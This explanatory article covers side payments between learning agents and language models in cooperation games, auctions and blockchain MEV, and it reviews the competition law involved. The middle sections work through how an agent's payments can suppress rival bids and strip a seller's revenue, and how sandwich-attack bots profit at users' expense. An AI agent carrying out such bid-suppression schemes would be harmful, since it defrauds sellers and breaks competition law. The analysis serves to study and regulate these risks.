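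In this prisoner's dilemma, each act of cooperation costs the cooperator 1 and gives the other player 2. The average payoff is therefore 1 plus the cooperation rate, which makes it possible to work out the rates in the second column:

| Condition | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share of possible gain, all four games |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners | 36% | 23% |
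| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 80% |

Most models could also design a contract that worked. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposals would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as would 94% in the public goods game. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often. The software then made the payments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have kept their promises.

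The trust game was harder. If player 1 invests, player 2 can share the proceeds, for 10 each, or keep all 20. If player 1 doesn't invest and player 2 chooses to keep, each gets 4. Apart from Claude, the models proposed contracts that supported investing and sharing only 50% to 67% of the time. Some of their other contracts may still have been good deals. Player 2 could offer player 1 slightly more than 4 for investing and keep almost 16. This produces the same total as sharing, but Tewolde and colleagues' measure would count it as a failure. Many of the allocators in Bracht's experiment with people did the same.

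Some contracts divided the gains unequally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 10.9 in the trust game, more than either player gets from sharing, while Qwen averaged 6.1. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 that each player gets if nobody contributes, though this figure is very uncertain (±0.62). Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

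Aversion to unequal deals seems to have influenced the language models' decisions much less than it influenced people's decisions in the laboratory. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their decisions. The most common reason was maximizing one's own payoff, and a dislike of inequality almost never came up. In this respect, the models were more like no-regret agents than like people.

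Contracts can also be too complicated for weaker models. Tewolde and colleagues tested models on a stag hunt, in which cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator. Every mechanism except contracts solved this game for GPT-4o and Qwen.

### How much do scale and wording matter?

Multiplying every payoff in a dilemma by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged. The payment needed to secure cooperation changes by the same factor, so in theory a user could scale its payments to match and get the same result. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave the same way when payoffs are scaled, in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*.

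The researchers ran 10,000 games of ten rounds, each between two copies of the same model. The models' goal was to minimize penalties, which were 0, 2, 6 and 10 for T, R, P and S in the basic version. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompts in five languages. They offered no payments.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
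|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the numbers were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales. Qwen cooperated slightly less at ordinary scales than at tiny ones. Averaging the five models hides much of this because their changes partly cancel out.

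Earlier tests found smaller effects. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o made almost the same choices in a sequential dilemma when a point was worth $5,000 as when it was worth $50. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports broadly similar play at ordinary and high payoffs, although Mistral Large defected more as payoffs rose. These results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues, because the largest changes in the latter came at the low end of the range, where the penalties were fractions.

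Han and colleagues also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. For Qwen, the difference was 91 percentage points. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini switched to cooperating more if told they were cooperative, but Qwen and Grok didn't. The study doesn't establish why. One possibility is that "cooperative" suggested helping the police, because the prompt described a criminal interrogation.

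The story around the game may matter even more. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 490 prisoner's dilemmas written as realistic high-stakes decisions, such as whether a defense minister should limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75% of them and GPT-5.2 in 59%. In *CoopEval*, both models defected almost every time without a mechanism to support cooperation. The two studies differ in both the story and the instructions, so it isn't clear which explains the gap. But a user who tested a model in one setting could badly misjudge the payment needed to get it to cooperate in the other.

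### Are language models no-regret agents?

Language models don't fit the assumption well in repeated play without payments, the case that matters most for the payment game. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, an agent gives up exactly 1 unit of payoff each time it cooperates, whatever the other player does, so its average regret per round equals its cooperation rate. That rate was about 0.77 in the repetition condition (with earlier rounds counting for more), whereas a Hedge agent's would start at 0.5 and fall.

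The models' stated reasons suggest why. In repeated games, they often mentioned influencing the other player's future behavior, which regret leaves out.

The same models had very little regret when they played the dilemma once, since most of them defected. They could infer from the payoffs that defecting was dominant, without learning it from experience. Using the payoffs this way also lets them respond to a contract immediately, as people can.

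Longer games give a better test. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports on five models that played 100 rounds. One model, Qwen, cooperated every time and earned 3 a round, so its regret was 100(T − R). Over 100 rounds, Hedge guarantees regret of at most about 5.9 times the payoff range, T − S. Always cooperating would therefore exceed that bound in any dilemma where T − R is more than about 6% of T − S.

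Ten rounds are too few to settle the question. In the dilemma that Han and colleagues used, the same guarantee would allow an agent to cooperate in up to 93% of rounds. Hedge would cooperate in only about 24% to 34%, depending on what the other agent did. Four of the five models cooperated more than that at every scale, and the fifth, Grok, did so at most scales. Han and colleagues also found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's, which isn't what one would expect from tit-for-tat.

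No finite experiment can prove that an agent's regret doesn't eventually go to zero. But a user deciding whether to pay first needs to know what the other agent does without payments. In the dilemma from *CoopEval*, a lone payer facing a no-regret agent could raise its earnings from 1 to almost 2. If the models were already cooperating, it would earn 2 without paying.

### Letting users choose the payments

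These experiments support the claims that payments can change what agents do and that some agents can work out useful payments for themselves. They don't test the theory's central claim, that a self-interested user can gain by choosing a payment policy for their agent when another user can do the same.

*CoopEval* comes closest in one respect. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population of users who gradually switch, over 1,000 steps, to the models that earn more. They updated each model's share of the population with the same exponential rule that Hedge uses, so the population as a whole acts as the learner. With contracts, welfare rose from 80% of the possible gain to almost 100%, as models that handled contracts badly became rarer. Without any mechanism, it fell from 7% to 2%. But the simulated users chose only which model to use, and the models proposed and accepted the payments.

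*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies users who decide whether to adopt an agent that schedules their appliances. In one example, two consumers both want to run an appliance at the same time. If they do, high demand raises the price and each pays $500. If one of them moves to a different time, the other pays only $250, but the one who moves has a total cost of $550, including $300 for the inconvenience. Neither wants to move, even though having one of them move would reduce their combined cost from $1,000 to $800.

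Perera and colleagues give agents an internal bonus for taking turns. They find that adopting such an agent doesn't put a consumer at a structural disadvantage, though consumers who don't adopt one sometimes benefit more. No money passes between the consumers, but a side payment would be natural to try here, since one consumer could pay the other slightly more than $50 to move and still save almost $200.

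*Stackelberg Learning with Outcome-based Payment* studies theoretically how a leader, such as a business, could learn what to pay. The leader commits to both a policy and payments for particular outcomes. In general, even planning the best combination of the two is computationally intractable. When the leader and follower share a goal, payments allow efficient learning, which can be hard without them.

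A direct test of the payment game would need two separate users, each setting a payment policy for their own learning agent and keeping what it earns. The (5, 3, 1, 0) dilemma would suit this test better than the payoffs used in *CoopEval*, because it gives a lone payer more than mutual cooperation does. With the *CoopEval* payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth just as much to users as being the lone payer, so they would have little reason to compete for that role.

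## Who outside the game gains or loses when agents pay each other?

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the prosecutor loses if both prisoners stay silent. Their silence raises welfare, which counts only the players' payoffs, but whether it is good for the rest of the public depends on whether they committed the crime. Payments between agents raise the same problem. Two users who can both pay each other end up no worse off than without payments, but this guarantee doesn't cover anyone else.

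In an auction, the outsider most at risk is the seller. Suppose that two bidders each value an item at 1 and can bid either 0 or 0.4. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. On average, they earn:

| Bids | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only bidder 1 bids 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Only bidder 2 bids 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
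| Both bid 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The auction is a prisoner's dilemma in which bidding 0 counts as cooperating. The payoffs T, R, P and S are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, so no-regret agents learn to bid 0.4. Player 1 can do better by paying slightly more than 0.1 for agent 2 to bid 0 and pledging a large payment if agent 1 bids 0.4. Both agents then cooperate, and player 1 gets almost 0.4 and player 2 just over 0.6, up from 0.3 each. The bidders' total welfare rises from 0.6 to 1, and the whole gain comes from the seller, whose revenue falls from 0.4 to 0.

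### Second-price auctions

Kolumbus and colleagues prove that payments can also hurt the seller in standard auctions, where agents can choose any bid and one item is for sale each round. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose player 1 values the item at 1 and player 2 values it at 0.5. If both agents bid these values, agent 1 wins and pays 0.5.

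Agent 2 earns nothing in that case whether it bids 0.5, 0.3 or zero, so it has no reason to keep its bid at 0.5. Even without payments, learning agents tend to leave the seller with less revenue than truthful bidding would. Because agent 2 loses nothing by bidding lower, player 1 can get it to bid zero with a very small payment.

Under player 1's policy, when agent 1 bids its true value of 1, it pays a tiny amount to every other agent that bids zero. It also pledges to pay the other agents a very large sum if it bids anything else, which makes bidding 1 its dominant strategy. The other agents can then win only by paying 1 for an item worth less than that to them, so they do best by bidding zero and collecting the tiny payment. Agent 1 therefore wins every round at a price of zero.

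Player 1's earnings rise from 0.5 to almost 1, and the seller's fall from 0.5 to 0. This works with any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ, and with any no-regret agents. It is also an epsilon-equilibrium of the payment game, because the pledge makes it too expensive for the other users to pay agent 1 to bid less.

The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, so the payments don't destroy any value. They move the seller's revenue to player 1, while the losing bidders get almost nothing.

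### First-price auctions

Buying out a rival costs much more in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. If agent 1 lowered its bid to take advantage of a rival's low bids, the rival could win cheaply by bidding slightly more.

The result for first-price auctions covers mean-based agents. These learning agents, such as Hedge, rarely choose an action whose past payoff is clearly worse than another's. Without payments, two such agents can settle only on an outcome where agent 1 wins at a price of about 0.5, the same as with truthful bids in a second-price auction.

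Player 1 could pay agent 2 slightly more than 0.5 for bidding zero, which is more than agent 2 could earn by winning. Both agents would then bid zero. But player 1 would keep slightly less than 0.5, so the revenue taken from the seller would go to player 2.

A smaller payment is better for player 1. Let v₁ and v₂ be the two values, and suppose that agent 1 pays η whenever agent 2 bids zero, where η is less than v₂. Agent 2 won't bid more than v₂ − η, because even if it won, it would earn less than η. Agent 1 can therefore be sure of winning with a bid of v₂ − η, which is η less than it would have to bid without payments. But it pays η only when agent 2 bids zero. Player 1's net gain is therefore η multiplied by the share of rounds in which agent 2 bids more than zero. In the mixed equilibrium that Kolumbus and colleagues derive, that share is (v₂ − η)/v₁, so

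player 1's earnings = v₁ − v₂ + η(v₂ − η)/v₁.

Among policies of this form, the best one for player 1 sets η at v₂/2. With a larger payment, player 1 would save more on its bids, but agent 2 would bid zero too often. When player 1's value is 1 and player 2's is 0.5, the best payment is 0.25:

| | No payments | Pay 0.25 for a zero bid | Pay just over 0.5 for a zero bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | just under 0.5 |
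| Player 2 | 0 | 0.25 | just over 0.5 |
| Seller | 0.5 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.910 | 1 |

With the payment of 0.25, agent 1 bids zero in half the rounds, agent 2 bids zero in three-quarters of them, and neither bids more than 0.25. In general, bids stay below half of v₂, so the seller loses more than half of its revenue, and in this example it loses about 80%.

The total also falls, because agent 2 wins 17.9% of the rounds even though the item is worth only half as much to player 2. The two bidders together gain about 0.31 a round and the seller loses about 0.40, a net loss of about 0.09. This is close to the largest possible loss, which is 8.96% of the full value and occurs when v₂ is about 51% of v₁.

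Kolumbus and colleagues simulated 100,000 auctions between two Hedge agents with these values and a payment of 0.25. The agents' bids closely followed the predicted distributions. In further simulations with other values, the share of auctions that each agent won also matched the theory, and other learning algorithms gave similar results. Checking the winning shares is useful because the theoretical shares assume independent bids, and learning agents' bids can be correlated.

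The result is weaker when both users can pay. Player 1 can always return player 2's payments and use the policy above, so in any equilibrium it earns at least 0.5625. The seller and player 2 then have at most 0.4375 between them. This proves that the seller earns less than the original 0.5, but not that it loses most of its revenue.

More competition also helps the seller. Suppose a third bidder values the item at 0.4. Agent 1 can no longer win with a bid below 0.4, so player 1 gains nothing by paying agent 2 to bid lower than that. The best payment falls to 0.05, bids stay between 0.4 and 0.45, and player 1 gains only about 0.004 a round. A reserve price of 0.4 (a minimum that the seller will accept) should have the same effect. In a second-price auction, a reserve price would still protect the seller, but additional bidders don't, because player 1 can buy zero bids from all of them for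 very little.

### Do trading bots already make such payments?

Kolumbus and colleagues cite maximal extractable value (MEV) as a case where payments by autonomous programs are already widespread and largely unregulated. MEV is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block on a blockchain and in what order. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a paper from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that blockchains have no single queue like the one on a traditional exchange. Whoever assembles a block can choose the order, and anyone can see many of the pending transactions.

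Traders known as searchers run bots that look for ways to profit from the order of transactions. In a sandwich attack, a bot sees that someone is about to buy a large amount of a token. It buys first, which raises the price the victim pays, then sells right after the victim's purchase pushes the price up further. The bot offers to pay for having its transactions placed in the right order. Searchers compete so hard that these payments often take most of their revenue from maximal extractable value (MEV), sometimes 90% or more.

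The sums are large but uncertain. ESMA cites an estimate that Ethereum's validators, who approve its blocks, received about $1.1 billion between September 2022 and June 2024, including ordinary tips as well as payments related to MEV. In *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (2025, revised September 2026), Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that Ethereum's users would have to pay nearly $7.2 million more a month, or about $0.21 per transaction, to undo the effects of reordering. This is the cost of keeping one's place in the block, not what users lost through worse prices. Mizrach and Yoshida also found more than one sandwich attack for every two blocks.

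Some outsiders benefit from MEV. Bots that buy a token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive bring the two prices closer together. Other bots speed up repayment of risky loans, which makes lending systems more efficient. But ESMA concludes that MEV extractors usually profit at the expense of ordinary users, who often don't know it is happening.

MEV shows that bots can make payments that depend on what someone else does, at scale and to the detriment of third parties. But it isn't evidence that rivals pay each other to stop competing, because searchers pay the people who control the order of transactions and bid against each other to do so. If searchers started paying each other to bid low, as in the first-price auction above, the builders and validators who now receive most of the money would be the first to lose, and the victims of sandwich attacks would be no better off.

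These payments also depend on trust. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) studies the sealed-bid auctions that Ethereum's block builders hold among searchers. A builder can see the winning searcher's strategy and copy it instead of accepting the payment. Suppose an opportunity is worth 100, the builder could get 80 by copying the strategy, and the searcher would normally bid 70. With a bid of 70, the searcher keeps 30 if the builder is honest and nothing otherwise. With a bid of 80, the builder gains nothing by copying, so the searcher keeps 20 for certain. The searcher should bid 80 if the chance of being copied after a bid of 70 is more than a third.

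In their data, bids for sandwich attacks were close to the full value of the opportunity, so builders had little to gain by cheating. Bids for some other kinds of MEV were much lower, which left searchers more exposed to cheating. This problem doesn't arise in the payment game because every promise is binding by assumption.

### Could AI agents pay their rivals?

Companies have built several systems that let AI agents spend money. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is an open standard for agents that buy from merchants. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. Another standard, x402, lets a program pay for each request it makes to an online service. Splunk reports roughly 75 million x402 transactions in thirty days, worth $24 million in total, or about 32 cents each. Nordic APIs' *A Guide to 5 Agent Payment Protocols* describes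 a third system, from OpenAI and Stripe, as better suited to purchases where a person is present than to fully autonomous agents.

These systems are for buying goods and services, so their transaction figures aren't evidence of side payments between competitors. They do make such payments cheaper, which matters because a payment policy like player 1's could require a very small transfer after every auction. In experiments, language models have also agreed on binding payment contracts when the software supported them.

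A payer also has to know what the other agent did, and how easily it can find out depends on the type of auction. In a second-price auction, if agent 1 wins and pays nothing, all the other agents must have bid zero. If the price is positive, agent 1 knows that somebody broke the deal, but can tell who only if it has a single rival. In a first-price auction, agent 1 pays its own bid and learns only that the other bids were no higher. It would need the auction platform to publish the losing bids, or some other way of checking them.

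Platforms could therefore make these deals harder by revealing less about individual bids. But this would also make collusion harder for outsiders to detect, unless platforms shared the bids with regulators.

### How does the law treat payments between rivals?

Competition law already covers the human version of player 1's policy. In its guidelines on public procurement, the OECD (2025) describes bid suppression, in which competitors agree not to bid, or to withdraw their bids, so that a chosen company wins. The winner may compensate them with subcontracts, cash or payments against fake invoices. The bidders in procurement are suppliers, so collusion raises the price instead of lowering it. Public buyers pay more or get less, and taxpayers bear the cost.

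Bid rigging is illegal in every country that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on the subject, and a crime in many of them. Companies that rig bids risk fines, criminal liability, claims for damages and exclusion from future tenders. According to a presentation by the OECD (2026), bid rigging is illegal "regardless of effects and implementation", so bidders could not defend the second-price scheme by arguing that the item still goes to the person who values it most.

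An illegal agreement is still illegal when software carries it out. The CMA cites a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry this out. It calls such conduct unambiguously illegal. In the UK, companies can be fined up to 10% of their annual turnover, and individuals can be disqualified as directors or criminally convicted.

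The law is less clear when nobody has made an explicit agreement. The UK's main prohibition applies to agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses. In the payment game, the users choose their policies independently, and user 2 may do nothing except let its agent learn, so it could argue that it never agreed to anything. That argument looks weak if user 1 deliberately told its agent to pay rivals for bidding zero and user 2 kept the money. That is much closer to a traditional cartel than to two pricing programs that independently learn to charge high prices, and the payments would leave a record.

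A case in which neither user planned the payments would be harder to classify. A firm might give its agent a budget and tell it to maximize profit, and the agent might discover that paying a competitor's agent raises profit. The law firm Bristows reports that in March 2026 the CMA said businesses are responsible for an AI agent's conduct in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. That makes it hard for a firm to blame its software, but it doesn't settle whether two agents' learned behavior amounts to an agreement between their owners.

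The CMA may not always need to answer that question, because it can investigate a whole market and remedy problems caused by coordination without establishing whether the firms had reached an understanding. The question may matter more elsewhere. The OECD note *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025) lists the attribution of liability and the implications of agentic AI among the areas that need further research.

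The legal status of MEV is also unsettled. ESMA notes that the EU's main regulation on crypto-assets doesn't explicitly mention it. In the United States, prosecutors charged two brothers with fraud in 2024 for allegedly taking $25 million from MEV traders within 12 seconds. A judge later acquitted them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The acquittal does little to settle whether extracting MEV from ordinary users is lawful because, as ESMA had pointed out, the prosecutors targeted the people accused of tricking the MEV traders, not the traders themselves.

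### Ending a conflict or rigging a market?

Payments can also settle conflicts that hurt outsiders as well as the players. The trade deal that ends the arms race in Gupta and Schewe's example would probably make neighboring countries safer too. In the cap game, nobody else loses if one player buys the other's cap. A ban on all payments between agents would rule out these deals along with the harmful ones.

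Whether a deal between agents harms outsiders depends on where the users' gain comes from. Outsiders may be unaffected or better off if the users gain by no longer damaging each other, but a seller or customers lose if the users gain by paying the seller less or charging the customers more. The agents' behavior doesn't show which kind of deal they have made, because Agent 2 learns to do whatever pays more, whether that means holding back from an arms race or from an auction.

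Sometimes the agents' gain comes partly from avoiding a real cost and partly from an outsider's loss. In the electricity example from Perera and colleagues, two consumers could save $200 between them if one paid the other to run an appliance at a different time. If the high price at peak times reflects the cost of running an extra power plant, the payment avoids that cost. If it is mostly extra profit for the supplier, the saving is largely a transfer from the supplier to the consumers. Even then, few people would object to two households making this deal, but two large buyers that coordinated their purchases to push down a supplier's price might attract the attention of a competition authority.

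Kolumbus and colleagues say that payments could improve efficiency, but they also regard users' incentives to pay as a potential risk for markets. The auction results support a strict rule against paying competitors to bid less. Users have no reason to count the seller's losses when they choose a payment policy, and the second-price scheme is profitable for player 1 even though it creates no value. A general presumption against side payments is harder to justify, because the same incentives can lead a user to pay for something that helps both players and harms nobody.
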